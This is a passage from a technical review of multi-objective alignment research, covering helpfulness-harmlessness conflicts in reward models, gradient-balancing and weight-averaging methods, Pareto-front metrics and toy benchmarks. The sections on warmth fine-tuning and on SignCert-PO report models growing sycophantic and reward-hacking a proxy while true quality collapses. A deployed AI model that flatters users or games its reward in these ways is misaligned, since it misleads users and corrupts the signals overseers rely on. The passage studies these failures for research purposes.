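Each specialist prefers the same kind of answer almost every time. The mixed model scores lower than the better specialist in each row, but it averages 75% over the two rows, while each specialist averages about 52%. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that, of the test items at least one specialist judged correctly, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This standard is very demanding, because two specialists with opposite fixed preferences would together judge every pair correctly.

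For each objective, the researchers then picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data and set their activations to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy by 22 to 30 points on six safety tests and raised it by about 25 points on the two tests where helping is the better answer. The researchers concluded that these neurons promote harmlessness and suppress helpfulness.

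However, weakening the reward model's signal would have much the same effect. On XSTest, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71% where refusing was better and rose from 5.8% to 33% where helping was better. Both changes are towards the 50% expected from guessing. The models' scores also clustered closer to zero. Only GPT-2 medium clearly reversed its preference, ending at 39% where refusing was better and 71% where helping was better.

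The helpfulness and harmlessness specialists relied on many of the same neurons. Of all the neurons selected for either objective, 50% were selected for both, compared with 30% when neurons were chosen at random. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons selected for only one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared set is about twice as large as either of the single-objective sets, but this accounts for only part of the larger drop in accuracy.

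The best evidence of conflict comes from copying the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. The researchers scored a task 1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. Scores averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tasks (0.38 for random neurons) and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks (0.09 for random neurons). The shared neurons seem to carry conflicting information on harmlessness tasks, with little sign of conflict on helpfulness tasks. Nobody has yet repeated the test on much larger reward models, where the deficit itself might be negligible.

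### Warmth and accuracy

Interference can also appear in the policy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 70B, to sound warmer. According to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the training data came from 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's 3,667 responses to be more caring, with instructions to keep every fact unchanged, so the new answers were meant to be warm and as accurate as the originals.

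The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes:

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above the average for plain questions.)

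Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style changed error rates by between −13 and +3 points, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the increase. The warm models did about as well as before on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length.

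Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. An instruction changes no parameters, so the link between warmth and error must already have been in the model. The researchers suggest that it comes from human writing, in which warm language often goes with avoiding disagreement. If so, the toy picture, in which an update for one prompt accidentally disturbs the response to another, is incomplete, because fine-tuning may also strengthen an association that the model learned in pretraining.

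The study measures a side effect of training for warmth alone. It does not show how accurate a warm model could be if developers also trained it for accuracy, and the preprint acknowledges that commercial training may balance the two better.

### Gradients that point in different directions

One response to interference is to change the training step. An objective's gradient g points in the direction in parameter space that increases the objective fastest, and a small step s changes the objective by approximately g·s. Two objectives' gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step along either gradient then lowers the other objective.

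Gradient surgery, a method from 2020, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds the results. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), from 2012, looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If the shortest average is not zero, stepping along it improves every objective.

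Suppose objective A has gradient (4, 0) and objective B has gradient (−1, 1). The table shows the step under each rule and how fast that step changes each objective. The steps differ in length, so only their directions are comparable.

| Rule | Step | Change in A | Change in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 |
| Gradient surgery | (2, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
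| Sum with B weighted three times as much | (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |

The plain sum makes B worse because A has the larger gradient. Gradient surgery and MGDA both avoid this, but so does a weighted sum with better weights. Both methods also produce weighted sums of the two gradients here, except that they choose new weights at every step.

Researchers often motivate methods such as gradient surgery with two-variable examples in which the objectives form a steep, narrow valley. At a point on the valley floor, the gradient of objective A might be (−10, 1) and that of objective B (10, 1). The large components cancel, so the plain sum is (0, 2), a short step along the valley. Gradient surgery gives (0, 3.96), a step about twice as long in the same direction, so doubling the learning rate would have almost the same effect at this point.

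These pictures can make conflict look more typical than it is in a large network. A third of random pairs of gradients are more than 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, but almost none are in a thousand dimensions. Real gradients are not random, so how often they conflict in a language model has to be measured. Large networks also train on noisy samples of data, usually with optimisers that already rescale the step for each parameter.

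Two teams tested the methods on real networks. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that a plain sum of the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation, matched or beat the complex optimisers in supervised and reinforcement learning. Their analysis suggests that many of these optimisers work partly as regularisers. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found no gain over ordinary optimisation of a weighted average of the losses. They also point to common training mistakes that can lead to poor results.

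These comparisons seriously weaken arguments from two-variable surfaces, though they leave some room for gradient methods in alignment. A multi-task network usually has different labels for each task, whereas alignment gives several scores to the same response. A network with limited capacity can also have a Pareto front with concave parts, which no fixed weighting of the objectives can reach. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues for the claim that weighted sums are inherently limited in the trade-offs they can find.

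### GAPO and PAMA

Li, Zhang and colleagues adapted MGDA to language models. They object that MGDA improves every objective by the same amount, so an objective that is nearly at its best slows the others. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length (or the square of its length) before finding the shortest average. Objectives with larger gradients then improve faster. In the example with gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), dividing by length makes A improve 2.8 times as fast as B. A second version lets users weight the normalised gradients.

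The researchers trained Mistral-7B on two datasets. Higher scores are better:

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before alignment | 2.33, 1.78 | 5.75, 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52, −11.77 | 9.44, −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21, 13.05 | −2.53, 13.07 |
| MGDA | 7.34, 5.94 | 10.90, 8.22 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48, 7.92 | 12.56, 9.82 |

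GAPO beat MGDA on all four scores. But on HH-RLHF, GAPO's model also scored higher on helpfulness than the model trained for helpfulness alone. Either the helpfulness run fell well short of what was possible, or the scores did not match the reward it trained on. Xin and colleagues warn about poorly tuned baselines, which could explain a weak helpfulness run.

Storing a full gradient for every objective takes a lot of memory, so GAPO uses only the gradients of the model's last layer. It can therefore miss conflicts elsewhere in the network, including conflicts in the kind of shared neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova studied.

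PAMA, the method in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025), chooses the weights from a response's advantage on each objective instead of comparing gradients. It replaces negative advantages with zero, then finds the weighted average closest to zero, which is always the smallest of the resulting values. For a response with advantages of 2 and 0.5, the combined signal is 0.5. With advantages of 2 and −1, it is 0, so the response has no effect on training. PAMA therefore reinforces only responses that do better than expected on every objective.

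This calculation takes almost no time, and the researchers could train a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card. They tested models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, with rewards such as harmlessness, humour, sentiment and length. In eight runs with the smallest model, PAMA achieved higher sentiment and length rewards than a fixed weighted sum, while a version of MGDA did no better than the sum. As in the experiments with dynamic weights, the baseline's lower scores on both rewards suggest that it had not maximised its own weighted sum. PAMA also changes the PPO algorithm by dropping negative advantages, so a fair test of its weights would need a baseline with the same change.

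### Why stationarity is weaker than optimality

Both papers offer a guarantee based on Pareto stationarity. A set of parameters is Pareto-stationary if the gradients give no direction that improves every objective at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Every Pareto-optimal point in the interior of the parameter space is stationary, but many stationary points are not Pareto-optimal.

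Part of the reason is that gradients describe only very small changes. Suppose two objectives are the same function of one parameter, with one peak of height 1 and another of height 2. The lower peak is stationary because no small change improves either objective, yet the higher peak is better for both. Even the bottom of the valley between the peaks is stationary, since both gradients are zero there.

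A method can also stop too early without any false peaks. The objectives A = −x² and B = −(y − 1)² do not conflict, since both reach their maximum of 0 at x = 0, y = 1. If MGDA starts at x = 0.5, y = 0, then A is −0.25 and B is −1. With very small steps, it improves both by the same amount, so when A reaches 0, B has risen only to −0.75. A's gradient is now zero, so MGDA puts all the weight on A and stops, although B could still rise to 0 without lowering A. Maximising the plain sum would have reached the best point for both. GAPO's rescaling should help here, but it does not help with false peaks.

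Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that stationarity is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality, although in their abstract they promise convergence towards a Pareto-optimal solution. He and Maghsudi describe a stationary point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse, which is the definition of Pareto optimality. They prove convergence only to stationarity, under assumptions such as smooth losses and a small enough learning rate. A model whose training has converged in this sense could still be dominated by another model.

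### Averaging separately trained models

If objectives interfered badly whenever they shared parameters, averaging the parameters of a helpful model and a harmless one should produce a mess. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found that averaging often works surprisingly well. They train one model for each reward, all from the same pretrained starting point, and then mix the parameters:

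$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

Sliding λ from 0 to 1 gives a whole range of trade-offs from two training runs. The method depends on two assumptions, which the researchers call working hypotheses. The first is that, for each reward R,

$$R(\theta_\lambda) \ge (1-\lambda)\,R(\theta_1) + \lambda\,R(\theta_2)$$

The right-hand side is the average reward from sending each request to one of the two models at random, so the mixed model must do at least as well as that average. The second assumption, that the mixtures cover the whole Pareto front, is much stronger. Since nobody knows the true front, Rame and colleagues compared the mixtures with models trained directly on weighted sums.

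They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to summarise text, with one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The two methods produced fronts of similar shape. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the weighted sums did better, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for the mixtures. On Reddit posts, the mixtures were slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186. They also averaged four models trained as assistants, each with its own reward model, but all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. Combining those is a much easier test than combining helpfulness with harmlessness.

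A simplified theory suggests why this works. Suppose each reward is 1 at its own model's parameters and falls with the square of the distance from them, reaching 0 at the other model's. Halfway between the two models, both rewards are 0.75, whereas choosing one of the models at random gives an average of 0.5 for each reward. If both rewards fall equally fast in every direction, no other parameters bring both rewards above 0.75.

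The mixtures can miss the best trade-off when the rewards are sensitive to different parameters, because λ moves all the parameters together. Suppose there are two parameters, and each reward is ten times as sensitive as the other to a different one. The halfway model still gets 0.75 on both rewards, but choosing the best value for each parameter separately would give 0.92. With a ratio of two instead of ten, it would give only 0.78.

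This theory is itself a toy task. Rewards with this shape always satisfy the first assumption, so the theory cannot describe the worst failure, in which the averaged network is worse than both of the two networks that were averaged. Pretraining seems to prevent this failure by keeping the fine-tuned models close together. The first assumption fails for networks trained from scratch, but in the fine-tuning experiments it still held after twice as many training steps.

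The original experiments revealed most of the known weaknesses. In image captioning, mixtures did best relative to weighted sums when the two metrics were similar, and weighted sums did better when one reward was METEOR, which conflicted with the others. In image generation, results worsened when the researchers added a reward that discouraged explicit content and was inversely correlated with image quality. In a task of locating small, medium and large objects, an equal mixture of the three specialists only matched the starting model's performance. Rame and colleagues expect less favourable results when rewards are completely opposed, because training then pushes the models further apart. A developer can check how well mixing works for a particular pair of models by trying different values of λ, which requires no further training.

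## Measuring trade-offs when the true front is unknown

Like Rame and colleagues, almost everyone who trains a language model on several rewards has no known true front to compare their results against. A researcher using Deep Sea Treasure can say that a method found two of the ten solutions, but with language models they can usually say only that one method did better than another, and even that can depend on how they measure it.

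### Hypervolume and distance to a front

To compute hypervolume, a researcher first picks a reference point that is worse than every solution. With two rewards, each solution y then marks out a rectangle with one corner at the reference point z and the opposite corner at y. The hypervolume of a set S is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting any overlap once:

$$\mathrm{HV}(S) = \text{area}\Big(\bigcup_{y \in S} [z_1, y_1] \times [z_2, y_2]\Big)$$

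In an invented comparison, one method produces a balanced model that scores 6 on both rewards. Another produces two specialists, which score (8, 2) and (2, 8). With the reference point at (0, 0), the balanced model covers an area of 6 × 6 = 36, and the specialists together cover 16 + 16 − 4 = 28, where the 4 is their overlap.

| Measurement | Balanced model | Two specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
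| Reference point (0, 0) | 36 | 28 |
| Reference point (−3, −3) | 81 | 85 |
| Reference point (−3, −3), first reward multiplied by 10 | 567 | 553 |

Moving the reference point away adds a strip of area along each axis. The strip is longer when the best score on that axis is higher, so the specialists gain more area. Multiplying the first reward by 10 reverses the ranking again, but only because the reference point stayed at −3. If the researcher also changes its coordinate for that reward to −30, both areas grow tenfold and the specialists still have the larger one. A nonlinear transformation, such as one that compresses high scores, can change the ranking even when the researcher applies it to the reference point too.

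*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the reference point to the worst value on each objective across all its experiments. With this rule, adding one very bad method to a comparison can change which of two other methods ranks higher.

The other common measure, inverted generational distance, takes each point v on a reference front P, finds the distance to the nearest solution in S, and averages these distances:

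$$\mathrm{IGD}(S, P) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{v \in P} \min_{y \in S} \lVert v - y \rVert$$

A method that finds only the nearest and deepest treasures in Deep Sea Treasure has a distance of 16.75 from the ten-point front, and a method that finds all ten has a distance of 0. Nearly all of the 16.75 comes from differences in treasure value, because treasure values go up to 124 while step counts go up to only 19.

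For a language model, P is unknown. Tan and colleagues built a substitute by pooling the results of all the methods they compared and keeping the undominated ones. They also report that their own method's front encloses all the others. If so, the substitute contains only their own method's results, and the distance between the two is zero however far those results are from the best possible.

They also measured how well each model followed its weights, using the cosine of the angle between the weights and the resulting rewards. An optimal policy can score low on this measure. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, the exact optimum for weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a cosine of 1.00 if the rewards are uncorrelated, 0.89 if their correlation is 0.8, and 0.66 if it is −0.8.

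### MOPO on toy tasks and on language models

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis, tested one algorithm in both settings. The algorithm, MOPO, learns from labelled pairs without a reward model. The developer picks a primary objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. MOPO then maximises the policy's chance of winning comparisons on the primary objective, with a KL penalty, while keeping its chance of winning on the others above their minimums. With two objectives, the solution is

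$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y) + \lambda\, q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where p and q are the response's chances of winning on the primary and secondary objectives. MOPO raises λ until the policy meets the minimum. This is the optimal policy for a weighted sum, except that the developer chooses a minimum and the algorithm works out the weight.

The simplest toy test has three actions. In one of its datasets, the first and third actions both beat the second on both objectives, and each beats the other on one objective. MOPO correctly gave the first and third actions equal probability.

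In a larger toy test, prompts x and responses y are numbers between 0 and 1. One pair of rewards is

$$r_1 = e^x + \sqrt{y} - y, \qquad r_2 = -\sin x - y^2$$

For any prompt, the first reward is highest at y = 0.25 and the second at y = 0. Responses between these values form the front, and all responses above 0.25 are dominated. MOPO came close to the known front for this pair of rewards and for a second pair, though the KL penalty limited how close it could get. DPO (direct preference optimisation) missed large parts of both fronts, whether it trained on one objective's labels, on response pairs where the objectives agreed, or on labels from a weighted sum of the objectives.

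Agnihotri attributes the last of these failures to relying on a single weighting. But on the first pair of rewards, varying the weights would move the best response smoothly from 0 to 0.25 and cover the whole front. The second pair is more like Deep Sea Treasure:

$$r_1 = (x+y)^2, \qquad r_2 = \log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$$

The first reward rises with y and the second falls, so no response dominates another, but the front curves inward. At x = 0, the response y = 0.71 scores 0.50 and −0.53. A coin flip between y = 0 and y = 1 does better, averaging 0.50 and −0.35, just as randomising did better for the submarine's routes.

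These tests show that MOPO can solve the problem it was designed for when the labels come from known rewards. The thesis also proves that MOPO's solution is Pareto-optimal if the minimums are high enough, but the proof sets them using a sorted list of scores from the true front. No such list exists for a language model. In practice, MOPO sets each minimum to a fraction of what its policy recently achieved, so the proof does not guarantee that the result is Pareto-optimal.

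Agnihotri then trained five language models, ranging from 1.3 billion parameters (phi-1.5) to 8 billion, and scored the results with publicly available reward models. The table shows phi-1.5's normalised scores on summaries of Reddit posts. RiC puts the desired rewards in the prompt, PARM uses one reward model for all the objectives, and MODPO is the method of Zhou and colleagues. The two versions of MOPO enforce the minimums differently.

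| Method | Avoiding hallucination, faithfulness | Human preference, faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RiC | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.39, 0.36 |
| PARM | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.47, 0.49 |
| MODPO | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.31, 0.30 |
| MOPO, log barrier | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47 |
| MOPO, Lagrangian | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.47, 0.45 |

Neither PARM nor MOPO dominated the other on the first pair of objectives. PARM dominated both versions of MOPO on the second pair, although the differences were within the reported variation between runs. In a test with three objectives on a 7-billion-parameter model, MOPO did better on helpfulness and humour, and PARM did better on harmlessness.

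MOPO is therefore competitive with good alternatives according to these reward models. This result is useful but much weaker than recovering a front, because every method in the table might be far below what phi-1.5 could achieve, and the reward models might be wrong about all of them. The evaluation also generated only 64 tokens for each chat response and 32 for each summary, so it may have missed problems in longer answers.

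*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper on MOPO, reports separately that MOPO recovers the true front on synthetic tasks and that it matches or beats other methods on real data.

### Checking reward scores with a language model judge

Algorithms such as MGDA can get stuck because they reject any step that makes an objective worse. Tan and colleagues' method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), is meant to avoid this by shrinking a response's negative advantage on one objective if its advantages on the others are positive enough. They scored their models with the reward models used in training and also with a separate language model.

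Suppose a response has an advantage of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, with equal weights. A plain weighted sum gives it 0.5, PAMA gives it 0, and PLC, at the setting the researchers list, gives it 0.98. If the harmlessness advantage is −5, the plain sum is −1.5 but PLC still gives 0.91, so training makes the response more likely. The researchers expect such losses to be temporary and to lead to better policies later. Testing this requires measuring each objective separately at the end.

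The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF prompts with two small open reward models. Those reward models then scored the results, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated answers to 500 prompts from 0 to 10. Each cell gives the reward score, then the judge's rating. (The paper's labels for the two specialists appear to be swapped, so the table names each after the reward it scored well on.)

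| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91, 5.79 | −1.23, 8.47 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.35, 3.57 | 1.12, 8.71 |
| Rewarded soups | −0.68, 4.03 | −0.09, 8.33 |
| GAPO | 1.72, 5.18 | −0.33, 8.87 |
| RiC | 1.42, 4.41 | −0.10, 8.56 |
| PLC | 1.93, 5.71 | 0.18, 9.28 |

PLC has the best average of the two objectives on both measures. This is good evidence for PLC, since no model was trained against the judge. But the two measures rank the six models much more similarly on helpfulness (correlation 0.89) than on harmlessness (0.31).

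The reward scores and the judge's ratings also give different fronts. PLC dominates every model except the harmlessness specialist on the reward scores, and every model except the helpfulness specialist on the judge's ratings. The helpfulness specialist's lead over PLC in rated helpfulness is only 0.08, which is less than the sampling error.

The reward model and the judge differ even more on the size of the trade-off. According to the reward model, the helpfulness specialist is 2.35 points less harmless than the harmlessness specialist, or about 1.7 standard deviations. According to the judge, the difference is 0.24 points out of 10, or about 0.1 standard deviations. The trade-off therefore looks large from the reward scores alone and almost absent from the judge's ratings alone. The judge may give high marks to nearly everything, or the reward model may penalise safe answers. Human ratings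 of the same answers would help to explain the difference.

The helpfulness reward and the judge also rank the model sizes differently. PLC's 1-billion-parameter model scored 1.08 on the helpfulness reward, far below the larger model's 1.93, but the judge rated it slightly more helpful (5.83 against 5.71). Tan and colleagues acknowledge that, without a standard evaluation, it is hard to tell whether training has reached the true front or just overfitted to the reward models.

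### How much of a trade-off comes from training

The front that researchers observe also depends on the training setup. Tan and colleagues trained models for humour and helpfulness at several values of PLC's temperature, which controls how sharply it shrinks negative advantages:

| Temperature | Humour | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| 0.05 | 1.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
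| 1 | 1.46 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.50 |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.05 turned a model that was better at helpfulness into one that was better at humour. The models at 0.05 and 1 both dominate the model at 0.5, the temperature listed for the main experiments. Some of this may be variation between training runs, but a researcher who had tried only one temperature would have drawn a different front for the same objectives.

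For a single reward, Monteiro Paes and colleagues could measure how far training falls short. They sampled 10,000 responses per prompt from the base policy and used the covariance identity to calculate the highest reward possible for each value of β. The divergence comes from the same samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{base}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta} - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

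In the locked-car example with equal weights and β at 0.25, this gives 2.54 − 2.42 = 0.12, as before. Repeating the calculation with β from 0.01 to 10 gives the best achievable reward at each divergence.

Best-of-n outperformed PPO and GRPO on both a 1-billion-parameter model writing summaries and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for safety. It stayed close to the limit at every n up to 10,000, while PPO and GRPO fell well short at every divergence tested, even though the researchers searched many settings and reported the best runs. This agrees with the normal example, where choosing the best of 19 samples gives a divergence of about 2 and raises the reward by 1.84, close to the limit of 2.00.

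These tests used one reward at a time, so applying their results to trade-offs is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Suppose two rewards are uncorrelated and the KL budget is 2. Training on the first alone raises it by 2.00, the most the budget allows. Training on both equally could raise each by 1.41, but the algorithm achieves only half of that, 0.71. A developer would conclude that adding the second objective reduced the first reward's gain by 1.29, but only 0.59 of that reduction was unavoidable, and the other 0.70 was a training shortfall.

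Best-of-n provides a check that takes little compute. A developer can sample several responses to each prompt from the base policy, keep the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards, and compare the average scores of the kept responses with those of the trained model at a similar divergence. If best-of-n does better on both rewards, at least part of the apparent trade-off comes from training. The developer could also use the covariance identity to trace the whole two-reward front for a given budget from base-policy samples, though this front would still consist of reward-model scores, with all their errors.

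Changing what training rewards can also change the balance between objectives, as in OpenAI's 2025 work on safe-completions. Safety training had mostly taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead rewards responses that are as helpful as the safety rules allow. OpenAI reported that this made models both safer and more helpful, with the largest safety gains on requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. It found this in controlled experiments and in comparisons of released models, which differ in many other ways.

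In the locked-car example, a model that learns only to refuse or to give full instructions averages 0.5 on each objective if it mixes the two evenly. The careful answer scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, so a model that learns to give it improves on both.

### Gold models and planted rewards

Some experiments fall between toy tasks and ordinary language model training. In these, the model produces real text, but researchers know at least part of the true reward. The most common method is to use a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did to trace overoptimisation.

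Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same set-up to test a way to reduce overoptimisation. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage. It multiplies each advantage A by

$$1 - \frac{\epsilon\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}{|A|}$$

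where h is the reward model's internal description of the response and h̄ is the group's average. With ε at 0.2 and an advantage of 0.5, a response at distance 1 from the average gets a weight of 0.6. One at distance 4 gets −0.6, which reverses the update.

The table shows how often, in per cent, the gold model preferred each model's responses to reference responses. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and BSPO changes how the reward model is trained.

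| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

Standard training made the model worse at following instructions. In the summarization experiment with Pythia, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed, and the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%. The researchers could not have detected this collapse from the proxy reward alone.

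The gold model provides a known truth, but the experiment leaves out human labellers' biases, as Gao and colleagues' study did. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold win rate, which a developer cannot do in real training. They judged their larger models with GPT-4.1 Nano instead, so the measure treated as the truth differed between experiments.

Researchers who know the gold scores still do not know the true front. They cannot tell from a win rate of 60% whether 80% was possible, though they could estimate this by applying Monteiro Paes and colleagues' calculation to the gold scores. Ono and colleagues also had only one objective. To test trade-offs, researchers would need a gold model for each objective and would have to report the objectives separately.

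Tasks that a program can check don't need a learned judge. Researchers can add a second reward whose effect they know in advance, as Li and colleagues did with brevity in mathematics. When their models collapsed into nine-token guesses, accuracy had clearly fallen. Agnihotri ran a milder test of this kind, using MOPO to keep responses within set lengths. Token counts can confirm that the average length stayed within the limits each time, although individual responses could still fall outside them. Measuring helpfulness still required a reward model.

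With a planted reward, the researchers already know the shortcut, so the experiment measures whether a method resists it but cannot show how the method handles errors that nobody expected. In work by Ichihara and colleagues, for example, a model answered in English because the readability score favoured it, which they had not planned. Checkable tasks also leave out questions on which people reasonably disagree, including many about helpfulness and harmlessness.

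### A better toy test

Most of the toy tasks discussed so far combine several assumptions, so when a result fails to carry over, it is hard to tell which one was responsible. A better test would start from a simple case and change one assumption at a time. A small extension of the normal example is enough to do this.

Give each response two qualities, u₁ and u₂, and two misleading features, e₁ and e₂, such as padding. Under the base policy, all four are normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the qualities are independent of the misleading features. The proxy and true rewards for each objective are

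$$p_i = u_i + e_i, \qquad r_i = u_i - \frac{g}{2}\, e_i^2$$

The reward model mistakes padding for quality. A little padding does almost no harm, but a lot makes the response worse. The researcher can adjust three numbers:

- c is the correlation between the two qualities.
- s is the correlation between the two misleading features, or how much error the reward models share.
- g is the proxy gap, which determines how harmful the misleading features become.

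With equal weights, a KL budget of K and exact optimisation, each reward changes by

$$\Delta p = \sqrt{K(2+c+s)}, \qquad \Delta r = (1+c)\sqrt{\frac{K}{2+c+s}} - \frac{g}{2}\cdot\frac{(1+s)^2 K}{2+c+s}$$

The table starts with all three numbers at zero and then changes them. The first three columns of figures use a budget of 2. The best possible gain is what training on the true rewards would achieve.

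| Setting | Proxy gain | True gain | Best possible true gain | True gain with a budget of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at zero | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| c = −0.5 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| s = 0.9 | 2.41 | 0.83 | 1.41 | 2.49 |
| g = 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| All three changes | 2.19 | −0.30 | 1.10 | −5.40 |

Each change produces a different pattern in the gains. A negative correlation lowers the best possible gain because the objectives themselves conflict. Shared error raises the proxy gain while lowering the true gain. The proxy gap does not affect the proxy gain and appears only in the true gain, which peaks at a budget of 8 and then falls. The true gain is 0.75 at budgets of both 2 and 18, so one measurement of it is not enough to tell which side of the peak the model is on.

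The changes also interact. Separately, they reduce the true gain by 0.42, 0.17 and 0.25. If these reductions added up, a gain of 0.16 would remain, but together the changes turn the gain into a loss of 0.30. Researchers should therefore test combinations after testing each change alone.

To test an algorithm, researchers would draw a large set of responses from this distribution and give the algorithm only their proxy rewards. If its proxy gain is 1.50 where the formula gives 2.00, training fell short by 0.50. The difference between the formula's true gain and the best possible true gain is the loss caused by reward errors. Ordinary language model experiments mix these two losses. In the first test, the policy should be a table with one adjustable number per response, so that shared parameters don't affect the result. Researchers could then repeat the test with a small network.

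The same design could work with real text. Two gold reward models would stand in for the true rewards, and two proxies would learn from their labels. Researchers could vary the correlation by changing the mix of ordinary and harmful prompts. They could create shared error by biasing both sets of labels towards long answers, and compare this with biasing one set towards length and the other towards an unrelated feature, such as lists. They could widen the proxy gap by removing very long answers from the proxies' training data, so that the proxies have to extrapolate.

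The researchers should keep the base policy, the KL budget and the number of labels the same throughout, and write down the toy task's predictions before training. They should also collect human ratings for a sample of the final responses, because the gold models could be wrong about the same answers as the proxies.
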